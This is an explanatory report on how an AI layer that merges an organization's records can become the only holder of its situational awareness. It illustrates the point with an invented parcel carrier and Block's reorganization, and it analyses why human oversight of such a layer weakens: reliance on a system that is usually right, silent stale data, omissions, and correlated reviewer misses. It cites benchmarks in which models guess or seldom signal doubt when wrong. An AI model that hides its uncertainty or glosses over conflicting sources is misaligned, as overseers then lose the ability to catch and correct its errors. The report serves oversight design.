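# Risks when one AI system is the only holder of an organization's situational awareness

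## What does it mean for one system to hold an organization's situational awareness?

Situational awareness is a grasp of what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. Fighter crews used the phrase before the human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave it its first formal definition in 1988, and people who study air traffic control, hospitals, power grids and emergency services have since adopted it. Ordinary organizations need it too. Somebody has to notice that deliveries are running late, work out why, and predict what will follow. That work has usually been spread across many people, with their records and instruments, and no one person has had the whole picture. Some organizations now want an AI system to combine the pieces into one current picture, and the payments company Block plans to have such a system do work that managers used to do. The worry is about a later stage,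 when no person and no other system can form that picture any more.

### Endsley's three levels

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of situational awareness, but *State-of-Science*, a review of the field by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, calls Endsley's model by far the most popular. The model has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. From here on, the example will be an invented parcel carrier with twelve depots.

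Perception occurs when a depot manager counts nine vans in a yard that should hold fourteen. Comprehension occurs when the manager learns that all five missing vans are in the workshop with the same worn brake part, and realizes that a whole batch of vans probably has the fault. Projection occurs when the manager works out that the other vans from the batch will reach the same mileage within days, and that the depot will have more routes than vehicles by Thursday.

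People can fail at any level. A manager may count the vans correctly and still blame the shortage on bad luck. The levels also show what is new about giving this work to an AI system. A screen of mileages and stock figures mostly helps a person with perception, and leaves them to do the comprehension and projection. A system that reports "expect a van shortage at four depots on Thursday" has done those as well.

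Stanton and colleagues' review calls the idea that a machine can have situational awareness "particularly controversial". The rest of this report does not depend on whether that idea is right. Here, a system "holds" situational awareness if it stores the relevant information and turns it into a picture that people act on.

### Awareness that no member has in full

A group can respond sensibly to a situation that none of its members fully understands. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues give the example of a fire crew. A handheld analyser shows that the level of toxic gas has crossed a threshold, and the fire-fighter carrying it recognizes the danger and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the fire-fighter pause in a doorway, takes the pause as a sign of trouble and orders the crew back to the vehicles. The commander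 acts correctly without reading the analyser, which records nothing about the crew.

This is distributed situational awareness, which is spread over several people and tools, none of which holds all of it. In shared awareness, by contrast, the members of a team all have the same understanding. Stanton and colleagues argue that sharing everything would often be a mistake, because people doing different jobs need different views, and making them explain their views to each other adds work, delays action and can draw attention to the wrong things. But they do need some idea of who is likely to know what, which the paper calls "meta-SA". The paper concludes that the links between the members of a system matter more to its awareness than the members themselves.

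The same paper applies the idea to the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, studied in the Royal Navy's land-based simulators. The researchers used observation and interviews to draw a network of sixty-four "knowledge objects", such as threat, range and radar, that the room as a whole has to keep track of. Twelve of these had five or more links to others, and none of the seven phases of the work drew on all twelve. Most information nevertheless passed through two people, the Principal Warfare Officer and the Anti-Air Warfare Officer, so awareness can be distributed and still have a hub. The ship also has an officer of the watch on the bridge, who keeps a lookout by eye and can overrule a manoeuvring order from the operations room if it looks dangerous. That officer has an independent channel, which in this report means a source of information about operations that does not pass through the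 system that joins information together.

The frigate study describes how such a room works. It did not test whether crews with better links fight better, and it presents its theory as still needing evidence. The pattern also appears in civilian work. *Distributed situation awareness in command and control* (2006), a case study of energy distribution, found that each agent involved had a different level of awareness and that these complemented one another.

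Psychologists reached a similar idea by studying couples. Transactive memory is a shared system for storing and retrieving information, in which each person remembers some things and also remembers what the other knows. For example, one partner may not know where the candles are but knows to ask the other. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested this on 59 dating couples. They kept some people with their partners and paired others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences from seven categories, including food, history and television, without talking. After working on a jigsaw puzzle for five minutes, each person separately wrote down the underlined words they could remember from the sentences.

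Couples left to themselves recalled 31.4 items between them, and pairs of strangers 27.6. Strangers provide a baseline because any two people will remember more than one. The experimenters told other pairs who should remember which categories. Strangers did no worse under such a scheme, at about 30 items, but real couples dropped to 23.75, probably because they already had an unspoken division of labour and the imposed one interfered with it. The couples' lead over strangers was modest, and Wegner and colleagues call it "not particularly robust"; the drop under the imposed scheme is the firmer result. The small overlap between what the two members recalled is more directly relevant to organizations. Averaged over all the pairs, about five items were recalled by both members and some twenty-three by only one, roughly four fifths of the pair's total.

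Students remembering trivia are very different from a company with job titles and filing systems, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about a firm. The mechanism generalizes better. Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, divides it into three activities: learning who knows what (directory updating), deciding who should remember a given item, and coordinating the search when somebody needs it. All three require upkeep. The 1991 paper ends by suggesting, though the experiment did not test this, that when a couple separates, each person loses what the partner knew. For a while, each also handles new information on the partner's subjects badly, because they never had to deal with it before.

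### The parcel carrier drops its morning call

The parcel carrier keeps its situational awareness up to date through a daily phone call. Every morning at half past six, the twelve depot managers, the head mechanic, someone from finance and someone from the weather desk talk for twenty minutes. One Monday a manager mentions that five vans are off the road. The mechanic says they all need the same brake part, which the supplier has not delivered. Finance explains that the supplier has stopped shipping because the carrier has not paid an invoice. The weather desk expects ice from Wednesday, which will slow every route and leave no vans to spare. None of these facts is alarming alone, but together they mean that the carrier will miss deliveries on Thursday unless somebody pays the invoice today.

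The call produces an overview of the day and keeps fifteen people informed about who knows what. It takes five hours of staff time every morning, and on most mornings nothing comes of it.

Then the carrier installs an AI system that reads the workshop tickets, the invoices, the vans' sensor data and the forecasts, and puts the picture together itself. Such a system is an integrating layer, meaning that it gathers an organization's scattered operational information and reports a single picture of it. The carrier's system works well, linking the invoice to the brakes on Saturday night, whereas the call would have caught the problem on Monday. It also answers questions at any hour. Managers start to skip the call, and after some months the carrier drops it.

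The carrier still has all the knowledge it had before. The mechanic knows brakes and finance knows invoices, but they no longer hear from each other, because each now deals with the layer. In Stanton and colleagues' theory, when one member of a system loses track of the situation, another can make up for it, as when a colleague warns a fire-fighter about gas. That requires a link between the two, and nearly all the links at the carrier now run through one piece of software.

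### When the layer becomes the sole holder

The carrier reached this point in three stages. At first the layer was **one source among several**. Managers read its summary before the call and corrected it during the call, and without the layer they would have had a usable picture in twenty minutes. Later it became the **main source**. Managers held the call only when something had gone wrong, but they still kept their own lists and knew whom to phone, and could have put a picture together in about ninety minutes. By the end the layer was the **sole holder**. The lists were gone, two of the managers who used to run the call had left, and the newer ones had never had to ask finance about a brake part. People who only monitor an automated system also become slower at taking over from it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

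Deciding where the last stage begins takes a test, and the one used here is this reference's own, not a published standard. It depends on reconstruction time, meaning how long people would need to rebuild an adequate picture of operations without the integrating layer. **The layer is the sole holder when reconstruction time exceeds the time left before harm.**

Suppose the carrier's layer stops at four in the morning, and the fleet will be stranded at six because nobody has yet ordered a repair. Staff need two hours to reach all the depots and have someone inspect the vans. The workshop needs another two to work out which parts the vans are waiting for. Finance then takes an hour and a half to trace the orders and find the unpaid invoice, and putting it all together takes another half hour. Each step depends on the one before, so the whole job takes six hours, and the carrier has only two.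 The layer is therefore the sole holder for this decision. It would not have been a year earlier, when the same job took ninety minutes.

Whether a layer is a sole holder depends on the decision being made. If the carrier is choosing next month's van leases, it can wait six hours, so the same layer on the same morning is not a sole holder. A layer that is usually only the main source becomes a sole holder when harm is an hour away, because ninety minutes is too long. An organization can therefore end up with a sole holder without changing the software, because experienced people leave or deadlines get tighter.

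People need to rebuild only the part of the layer's picture that the decision requires. To save Thursday's deliveries, the carrier needs to know about the brakes and one invoice, but not the fuel figures. However, some information may exist only in the layer. If drivers report faults only to the layer and nobody keeps a copy, telephone calls won't recover the reports, and people will have to inspect the vans again.

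An organization can start rebuilding its situational awareness only when somebody notices a problem. If the layer stops, somebody will notice within minutes. If it keeps running with wrong information, noticing may take much longer. Suppose harm is eight hours away when the error begins, and nobody suspects anything for six hours. A six-hour rebuild would have been fast enough if it had started immediately, but now it will finish four hours too late.

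### Human oversight, and three routes to harm

Human oversight means that people monitor a system, judge its output and can correct, override or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight must be deliberate, so an organization must assign it to particular people and train them for it. Gaube and colleagues judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The least demanding form they describe is handover, where a person takes over when the AI system fails. Even handover requires enough situational awareness to take over safely, and detecting the system's errors requires more.

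The carrier has to oversee both the depots and the layer, and the layer affects these two tasks differently. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. An integrating layer collects scattered signs, so it may well make the depots easier to oversee. But the same paper lists disagreement between an AI system's output and a valid outside benchmark as one of the signs that help people oversee the system, and the morning call was that benchmark for the layer.

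The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system in a safe state. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement is not yet in force. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That list includes AI used in employment, so it might cover a layer that also assessed drivers, but might not cover one that only tracked vans and invoices.

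The layer can harm the carrier in three ways. It may be wrong, for example because it counts a van as repaired when the workshop has only closed the ticket. It may be unavailable, as on the morning when it stops working at four. Or someone may manipulate it, such as a depot manager whose bonus depends on the figures, a supplier that wants its invoice at the top of the list, or an intruder who wants to keep the vans in the yard.

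## Are organizations building such a layer, and why?

Block is openly trying to build one. It owns Square, which handles payments for shops and restaurants, and Cash App, which people use to send, save and borrow money. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that Block would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, saying AI tools let a much smaller staff do more. Block's share price rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning (Kurtenbach, 2026). On 31 March Dorsey and Roelof Botha, a member of Block's board, published an essay on what should replace the old management structure.

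### Block's argument about hierarchy

*From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, by Dorsey and Botha, begins with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century, six centuries a cohort, and ten cohorts a legion of about 5,000. Commanders at each level collected reports from below and passed orders down. Dorsey and Botha see this as a way to move information among thousands of people when one leader can manage only three to eight, although the centurion in their example oversaw ten tents. Prussian staff officers and American railway managers later did the same job, and Dorsey and Botha say middle managers do it today.

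When each leader manages fewer people, the organization needs more levels, and information moves more slowly. With eight people under each leader, four levels below the chief executive hold at most 4,680 people (8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096), so a company of 6,000 needs a fifth. In Sequoia's podcast interview *Jack Dorsey*, Dorsey said Block had about five levels and that he wanted two or three within the year. For a company of 6,000, three levels would require about 18 direct reports per leader, and two levels would require 77. Nobody can follow the work of 77 people by talking to them, so the plan depends on software to follow it.

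The company that Dorsey and Botha describe has four parts. Its capabilities are basic financial services such as payments, lending and payroll. Its two world models, one of the company and one of its customers and merchants, are continuously updated. An intelligence layer combines capabilities into an offer for a particular customer, and interfaces such as Square and Cash App deliver it. For example, if the customer model predicts that a restaurant will run short of cash in a slow season, the intelligence layer can put together a short loan and offer it before the owner looks for one, without a product manager having decided to create that product. If the layer cannot make a suitable offer because a capability is missing, Block knows what to build next.

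The company world model matters most here because it is an integrating layer in the sense used above. It tracks what people are building, what is holding them up and where resources are going, information that managers used to gather and pass along. What Dorsey and Botha call the intelligence layer mostly serves customers.

People would have three roles. Individual contributors would build and operate the parts. A directly responsible individual would own one problem, such as merchants leaving in a particular market, for perhaps 90 days, and could pull in people from other teams. Player-coaches would train colleagues while doing the same kind of work themselves. The model would give all of them the context that a manager once did. Dorsey suggested to Sequoia that board members could question it too, instead of waiting for quarterly slides. Both men denied that the AI would make most of the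 decisions, and the essay leaves ethical questions, new situations and the highest-stakes decisions to people.

Dorsey and Botha's argument is weakest where they treat passing on information as nearly all that hierarchy does. Managers also judge the reports they relay, but Dorsey and Botha count only the delay and put no value on the check. At the invented parcel carrier, for example, a depot manager will ask again if a workshop that had no parts yesterday reports that all the vans are fixed.

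Both authors also gain if readers believe them. Dorsey had just dismissed two fifths of his staff. Botha is Block's lead independent director and a partner at Sequoia, the venture capital firm that invested in Block and published the essay. Block's board had approved the cuts after discussing them for less than three weeks.

Over-hiring and a profit target could also explain the cuts. According to Fortune (2026), Dorsey acknowledged that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, partly by building separate organizations for Square and Cash App, though he said it had corrected that structure in 2024. eWeek's *More Tech Layoffs* reported that he also set a target of more than $2 million in gross profit per person, four times the pre-pandemic level. Block forecasts about $12.6 billion in gross profit for 2026, which would meet that target with 6,000 employees, at $2.1 million each. A company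 can reach such a ratio by cutting staff, whether AI or managers coordinate the remaining employees.

### What has happened at Block since

Most of Block's reported results concern software. In a letter to shareholders of 7 May, part of Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), Dorsey wrote that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live code in mid-April as in January. A tool called Builderbot checks proposed changes against a broad view of the company's systems. Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed more than 90% of change requests in early April, and Builderbot made 15% of the changes with a person making only the final decision to release. The rate of incidents after a change was more than 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. Payments Dive reported that, from June, AI agents helped write and review nearly all such changes.

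These figures come from Block and measure how fast it changes code and how often a change breaks something. Better measures of a company world model would include how soon people learn that a project has stalled and how often the model's account of the project is wrong.

In August an analyst asked Dorsey for proof that the reorganization was on track. He answered that it definitely was, and that the best proof was how fast Block released products, according to Statementdog's transcript, *Block, Inc. (XYZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. He added that the company was gaining a more cohesive "context and memory", and gave Buzz as the best example. Buzz is a free, open-source workspace that people share with AI agents. Constantin (2026) presents it as a rival to the messaging service Slack in *Jack Dorsey’s Block takes on Slack with Buzz*. PYMNTS reported in *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*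 (2026) that the software logs every agent's actions under that agent's own identity.

Block has since begun selling such tools. In November it launched Builderlab, a platform for other companies that builds on Buzz, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (Faye, 2026) describes agents that work as named teammates and leave a record people can audit. *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (品傳媒, 2026) reports that Block expects its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. Block therefore now has a commercial reason to call the experiment a success.

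Block's gross profit in the third quarter was $3.24 billion, 22% more than a year earlier. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, credit Cash App and steady consumer spending, which would have helped Block under any management structure. Losses on transactions and loans also rose, by 65.6% to $601.7 million, as lending expanded. Neither the profit growth nor the increase in losses shows whether the world model works.

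On 4 November, the day after those results, Block told more employees that they were losing their jobs, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert that relays Business Insider's reporting. The internal notice covered customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. It mentioned better tools for routine tasks but did not name AI. Block has not disclosed how many people are leaving. In February, Dorsey had defended a single deep cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust.

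### How scattered records become one picture

In Dorsey's short description, Block collects its messages, documents, code and recorded meetings, and people can question an AI system that draws on them. Such systems generally work in six steps, and information can be lost or become outdated at each step, as the parcel carrier's brake problem shows.

The first step uses connectors, small programs that log in to other systems, such as the mail server, the workshop's tickets, the code store or the ledger, and copy whatever has changed. They miss anything that nobody recorded. If the mechanic tells a driver that the new brake parts look wrong too, no connector will copy it. Connectors also run on different schedules. The ticket system may send each change within seconds while the ledger sends one file a night, so at noon the layer is combining today's tickets with yesterday's invoices. If a connector's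 password expires, the last good copy stays in place and looks like current data.

The layer also has to check who may read each record before it answers, since drivers, for example, should not see salaries. A depot manager without access to finance records may therefore learn that five vans need a part, but not that an unpaid invoice is the reason, and the answer may not show that anything is missing. In practice, the "one picture" differs slightly between users. The permission lists also go out of date when people change jobs.

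The layer then has to find the relevant records. A language model can read only a limited amount at once, so the software usually divides the records into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the question and retrieves only the closest passages, say twenty. A search about vans will easily find tickets about brakes, but it may miss the decisive record if that is a note that account 4471 is on hold, which mentions neither. If an answer needs four facts, and the search finds each of them 95% of the time independently of the others, it finds all four only 81% of the time. Some systems search repeatedly, going from the van to the part and from the part to the supplier, which helps provided that each record contains a clue to the next.

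The layer stores some of its conclusions as memory to avoid repeating this work. For instance, it stores that the brake supplier delivers within two days, which was true in March. When the supplier stops shipping to the carrier in June, the note stays wrong unless the designers have linked it to the delivery records it was based on.

Summaries can also lose information about how certain the writer was. For example, a mechanic writes that four vans have the worn part and the fifth probably does, but the daily summary lists all five as having it. A weekly summary made from the daily ones cannot recover the mechanic's uncertainty about the fifth van.

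In the last step, agents act on the layer's picture. One agent orders the brake part and closes the ticket. The connector copies the closed ticket into the layer, which then records the van as repaired, treating a result of its own output as a report from the workshop.

Delays also add up across steps. If the workshop enters its tickets an hour late, the connector runs hourly and the layer rewrites its summary every four hours, a manager may be reading six-hour-old information under a heading with the current time. This is a silent failure, in which the system looks normal while its information is stale, incomplete or wrong. Designers can make such errors easier to find by showing the source and time of every fact. A log like the one in Buzz helps people trace which agent did what, but an entry can be accurate even when the action it records was a mistake, as with a part that the van did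 not need.

### Other products, and how widely organizations use them

Dorsey says other businesses can copy Block's strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). They can already buy many of the pieces. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers from the mail, chats and documents a user has permission to see. Glean sells a search engine and assistant that connect to many kinds of workplace software. Palantir's Foundry comes closer to an operational picture. It links data to the things the data describe, such as an aircraft or an order, and lets people and agents change the underlying records from the same place. A company can buy any of these products and still keep all its managers and its morning call.

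Adoption figures are only loosely relevant. In *The State of AI*, a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organizations were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with them. No more than 10% reported scaling them up in any single business function. The survey is more than a year old, and it counted agents of every kind, including those that only answer customers' questions. Organizations with one layer across the whole business must have been a much smaller group.

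At least one other company has changed its management in the same direction as Block. Fortune reported in May 2026 that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had cut 14% of its staff and replaced managers with player-coaches. However, a company can adopt the player-coach role without building a world model.

### What is wrong with human reporting

The first argument for such a layer is that news travels slowly up a hierarchy. If news moves up one level at each day's meeting, it takes five days to climb five levels. Some of it is also lost on the way: if each of five managers passes on 80% of what matters, only 33% arrives. Real organizations do better than these calculations suggest, because people hear the same news by several routes.

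People also have reasons to leave things out. Botha told Sequoia that in many companies employees jockey for position and it is not always clear what is true. Dorsey added that executives depend on people to tell them things, and that politics, emotion and even empathy can stop people from doing so. Views within one organization can also differ widely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it nearer 1 in 100,000.

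A layer that read the engineers' documents could have shown their estimate to every manager. That would have helped, though perhaps not enough, since engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued against the launch the night before and their managers overruled them.

The advantage is easier to see for everyday problems. Most stalled projects and unpaid invoices happen because people who each know part of the problem do not talk in time, not because anyone is covering it up. A layer can put that information together sooner, as the parcel carrier's did. An organization that refuses such a system will keep missing problems it could have known about.

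### Hayek's objection

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument against collecting knowledge in one place. He was attacking central planning of whole economies, but the argument also applies to large firms.

Hayek pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge rarely reaches central planners because they work from statistics, and compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details. The right decision often depends on those details, which change quickly. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. That person still needs some information about conditions elsewhere, which prices supply in compact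 form. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economize without having to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin.

Botha compares Block's plan to a market, in which good signals let many people act well without orders from above. The comparison only partly works, because a market doesn't need anyone to gather what all the traders know, while Block's plan starts by gathering it. Dorsey and Botha also call money the most honest signal in the world. A payment is good evidence of what somebody bought but poor evidence of why. If a restaurant's sales have halved, it may be losing customers, or the owner may have closed for a family wedding.

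Recorded work and language models weaken Hayek's argument. A planner in 1945 had to turn a foreman's remark into a number, but a language model can take the remark itself, such as "the brakes squeal when it is cold", and match it with similar remarks from eleven other depots within minutes. The person on the spot can also query the layer and still make the decision, so an organization can now collect information centrally without also making decisions centrally. At a remote company such as Block, where colleagues communicate mostly in writing and on calls that software can record, much of what people know about work in progress is already on file.

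Such a layer can't use information that nobody records. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge this when they say that people at the edge pick up trust and the feeling in a room. Some knowledge doesn't exist until a person goes to look, as when a depot manager walks through the yard because it seems too quiet. Parcel carriers and hospitals have far more knowledge of these kinds than software companies do, so even complete success at Block would be weak evidence that the layer would work for them.

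But Hayek's argument is little reason to worry less about sole holders, because a layer can lack much of the important information and still be the only place where the rest comes together.

### How close is any organization to a sole holder?

No organization appears to have measured and published whether its people could rebuild a company-wide AI layer's situational awareness before harm occurs, so any assessment of where an organization stands on this is a judgement.

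Block was at an early stage when Dorsey and Botha wrote, and they expected parts of the plan to break before they worked. Dorsey told Sequoia that getting the world models to predict was still "a research bet". Block still had about five layers of people, so the company world model was probably one source of information among several, though becoming the main one. The shift may be further along for Block's code. If AI tools check nearly every change against a view of the whole system, engineers have less reason to keep that view in their heads, although the people who approve releases may still have it.

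Buzz could speed this up. Dorsey said on the August call that Block built it partly to remove single points of failure (components whose loss stops everything that depends on them) at outside vendors. If everyone at Block works in Buzz and the company's memory accumulates there, Block will still have a single point of failure, but in-house.

Staff cuts can also lengthen reconstruction time even before the software is finished. Dorsey told Sequoia that, to decide how many people to keep in February, his team estimated the minimum needed to keep the service running, then to satisfy regulators, and then to meet Block's commitments to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They added a margin for mistakes, and they did make some. His account includes no estimate of how many people Block would need to work out what was going on without the AI system. Block cut more than 4,000 jobs and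 lost much of what those people knew about whom to ask, which they may never have written down.

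## Why would human oversight weaken if the layer is usually right?

The risk to oversight comes mostly from integrating layers that work well. People would keep checking a layer that made mistakes every day, and they would keep the lists and phone numbers they need to check it. They have little reason to do either when the layer is right 199 times out of 200.

### Noticing an error takes a comparison

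Someone has to notice that the layer is wrong before anyone can correct, override or stop it. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a signal detection task, in which an overseer looks for signs of trouble in a large volume of normal output. The signs have to be available, and the overseer has to detect them and interpret them correctly. Training and better screens help with detection and interpretation, but they don't help if the signs never reach the overseer.

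A manager can spot an error in one line of the report only by comparing that line with something else. Suppose the parcel carrier's layer lists van 31 as repaired. The line would look the same if it were false, but the manager could notice the error if the van were still up on the ramp, the mechanic said otherwise, the manager remembered that the workshop had no parts yesterday, or another line of the report listed the brake part as still on order.

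The manager can check the layer's report against the van, the mechanic or memory because none of these depends on the layer. If everything the manager compares comes from the layer, review tests only whether the report is consistent with itself. This can catch a van listed in two cities at once, but a consistent report can still be wrong. If a wrongly closed ticket leads the layer to count van 31 as repaired, the layer will also include it in Thursday's fleet, give it a route and drop the part from the shopping list, and all these entries will agree.

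Asking the layer to explain itself doesn't help much, because the explanation draws on the same records. Opening the original ticket in the workshop's own software is better. It shows whether the layer misread the ticket, though not whether the mechanic closed it by mistake.

People also check reports against what they already know about the work. A manager who knows that a brake job takes most of a day will doubt a report that the workshop finished five before lunch. That knowledge comes from having done the work, and it may fade once the layer does the work instead.

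### Why a good record discourages checking

If one report in 200 is wrong and checking a report against the yard takes ten minutes, a manager who checks every report will spend about 33 hours, on average, for each error found. Few managers would keep that up, and most employers wouldn't want them to.

Deferring to the layer is also usually the right choice. Suppose a manager judges whether each van is fit to drive and is right 95% of the time, while the layer is right 99.5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 5.5% of the vans, and the layer will be right in 91% of those disagreements, so a manager who always defers will make far fewer mistakes than one who never does.

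Yet the manager's disagreements with the layer are the carrier's best clue to the layer's errors. About one in eleven of them reveals an error by the layer, compared with one in 200 reports picked at random, so it makes sense to check the van when the two disagree. This works only if the manager formed an impression before reading the layer's answer, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to adopt it.

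In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call the gap between how far people rely on a system and how far independent evidence would justify that reliance "calibration debt". They expect the gap to grow through uneventful use, because severe failures are too rare to correct it. Their paper offers a framework and does not measure how common the problem is. They do point out that approval records are a poor way to measure it, because managers may approve nearly everything unchanged either when the layer is excellent or when their review has become a formality, and the records look the same in both cases.

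### How reliable are current models?

Such a layer will rely heavily on language models, and the best of them are right about most things. Two kinds of test show what happens when they are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests whether models can recall facts in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of these where it gave a wrong answer instead of giving a partial one or admitting that it did not know. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, so it rarely guesses. Artificial Analysis' posts from October and November 2026 put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, both at maximum effort.

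The model with the best overall score, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and left about 9% unanswered. About one in eight of the answers it gave were therefore wrong.

These are hard questions that models answer from memory, whereas a layer looks things up, so the carrier should expect far fewer errors. The figures matter when the layer's search finds nothing useful. The manager can follow up if the model admits this, but a guess hides the gap. Buyers can choose a model that seldom guesses, and some developers have improved quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm has since removed the easiest questions, so the November figure for GPT-6.2 Astra does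 not show that OpenAI's models have got worse again.

The other kind of test measures consistency. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and they put each question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%. On groups without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

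Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the test overstates how often models slip in ordinary work, and the pattern of errors is more useful than their number. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, where asking again would only have produced another wrong answer. Models also seldom signalled doubt when they were wrong. According to an AI judge that labelled the failures, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. In 40% of all failed cases the answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one. If a yard holds nine vans, a manager would notice at once if the layer counted eighty, but would probably accept a count of eight.

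### Omissions leave nothing to question

Both tests score a model's answers to questions, so neither measures what the model leaves out of a report when nobody has asked about it.

A false statement is easier to catch than an omission because it gives the reader something to check. If the layer's morning summary wrongly lists van 31 as repaired, anyone who doubts it can go and look at the van. But suppose the summary correctly covers the weather, two absent drivers and a late trailer, and omits that the brake supplier has stopped shipping. A manager who checks every sentence will find no error, and will probably trust the summary more as a result.

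If the carrier's systems record 5,000 events in a day, a twenty-line summary has to leave out almost all of them. Most should be left out, but it may not be clear that omitting a particular event was a mistake until the vans run out on Thursday.

A summary can look tidy because it leaves out a conflict between sources. If the workshop's tickets show five vans waiting for parts and the stock list shows those parts on the shelf, one of the records is wrong, and the conflict is a warning. A layer that picks the more likely version and reports a single figure removes that warning. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that systems show conflicting sources instead of silently reconciling them.

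To find omissions, someone overseeing the layer has to start in the workshop or the yard, rather than with the report, and check whether what they find there appears in it. Financial auditors work in both directions. They start from the ledger and look for delivery notes to test whether the recorded sales are real, and they start from the delivery notes and look for ledger entries to test whether the ledger is complete.

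On the carrier's morning call, managers heard about problems they hadn't asked about, though no one had planned it that way. The mechanic mentioned the missing parts simply because they were on his or her mind. The layer will answer a question about the supplier at any hour, but a manager who has heard nothing about the supplier has no reason to ask.

People leave things out as well, and the layer may well omit fewer important facts than fifteen tired people on the phone.

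### Why a second reviewer of the same report adds little

Having two managers review every report helps much less if both can miss an error for the same reason. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once because they share something. Two pumps, for example, make a plant much safer if they break down for unrelated reasons, but hardly safer if both stand in the same basement when it floods.

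The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate how much this matters. Let *m* be the probability that one reviewer misses a problem, and let β (beta) be the share of those misses that have a common cause and so affect every reviewer. The common cause strikes with probability β*m*. Each reviewer also has misses of their own, with probability (1 − β)*m*, and for two reviewers to miss the same problem in this way, both must slip. The probability that both miss it is therefore about

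β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)²

Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of problems, so *m* = 0.05. With β = 0.5, the first term is 0.025 and the second is 0.025², or about 0.0006, for a total of roughly 0.026. For three reviewers, the second term becomes 0.025³.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Two reviewers both miss the problem | Three reviewers all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
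| 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

A second reviewer cuts failures from 5% to 0.25% if the reviewers' misses are unrelated. If half of the misses have a common cause, the second reviewer only halves the failures, and a third barely reduces them further. Adding more reviewers can't bring the failure rate below β*m*, where *m* is one reviewer's miss rate and β is the share of misses with a common cause.

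Nobody appears to have measured β for managers who read an AI layer's reports, and it must vary with the kind of error. β could be low if the report contains a false statement about a van, because one manager may happen to know that van. It will be close to 1 if the report leaves out the unpaid invoice and the managers have no other source, because all of them will miss it for the same reason.

Adding a careless check with its own source of information can prevent more misses than adding a careful check without one. Suppose a reviewer at a desk misses 5% of problems and a depot manager who walks around the yard misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same problem 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.2). Two desk reviewers who each miss 5% will both miss a problem 2.56% of the time if half of each one's misses come from a shared cause (β = 0.5).

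Kelly and colleagues found some evidence that people and models make mistakes on different kinds of question. Across 19 kinds, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were poor at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. The people and the models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. The result is still encouraging, but only for a manager who counts the vans in the yard instead of reading the layer's count at a desk.

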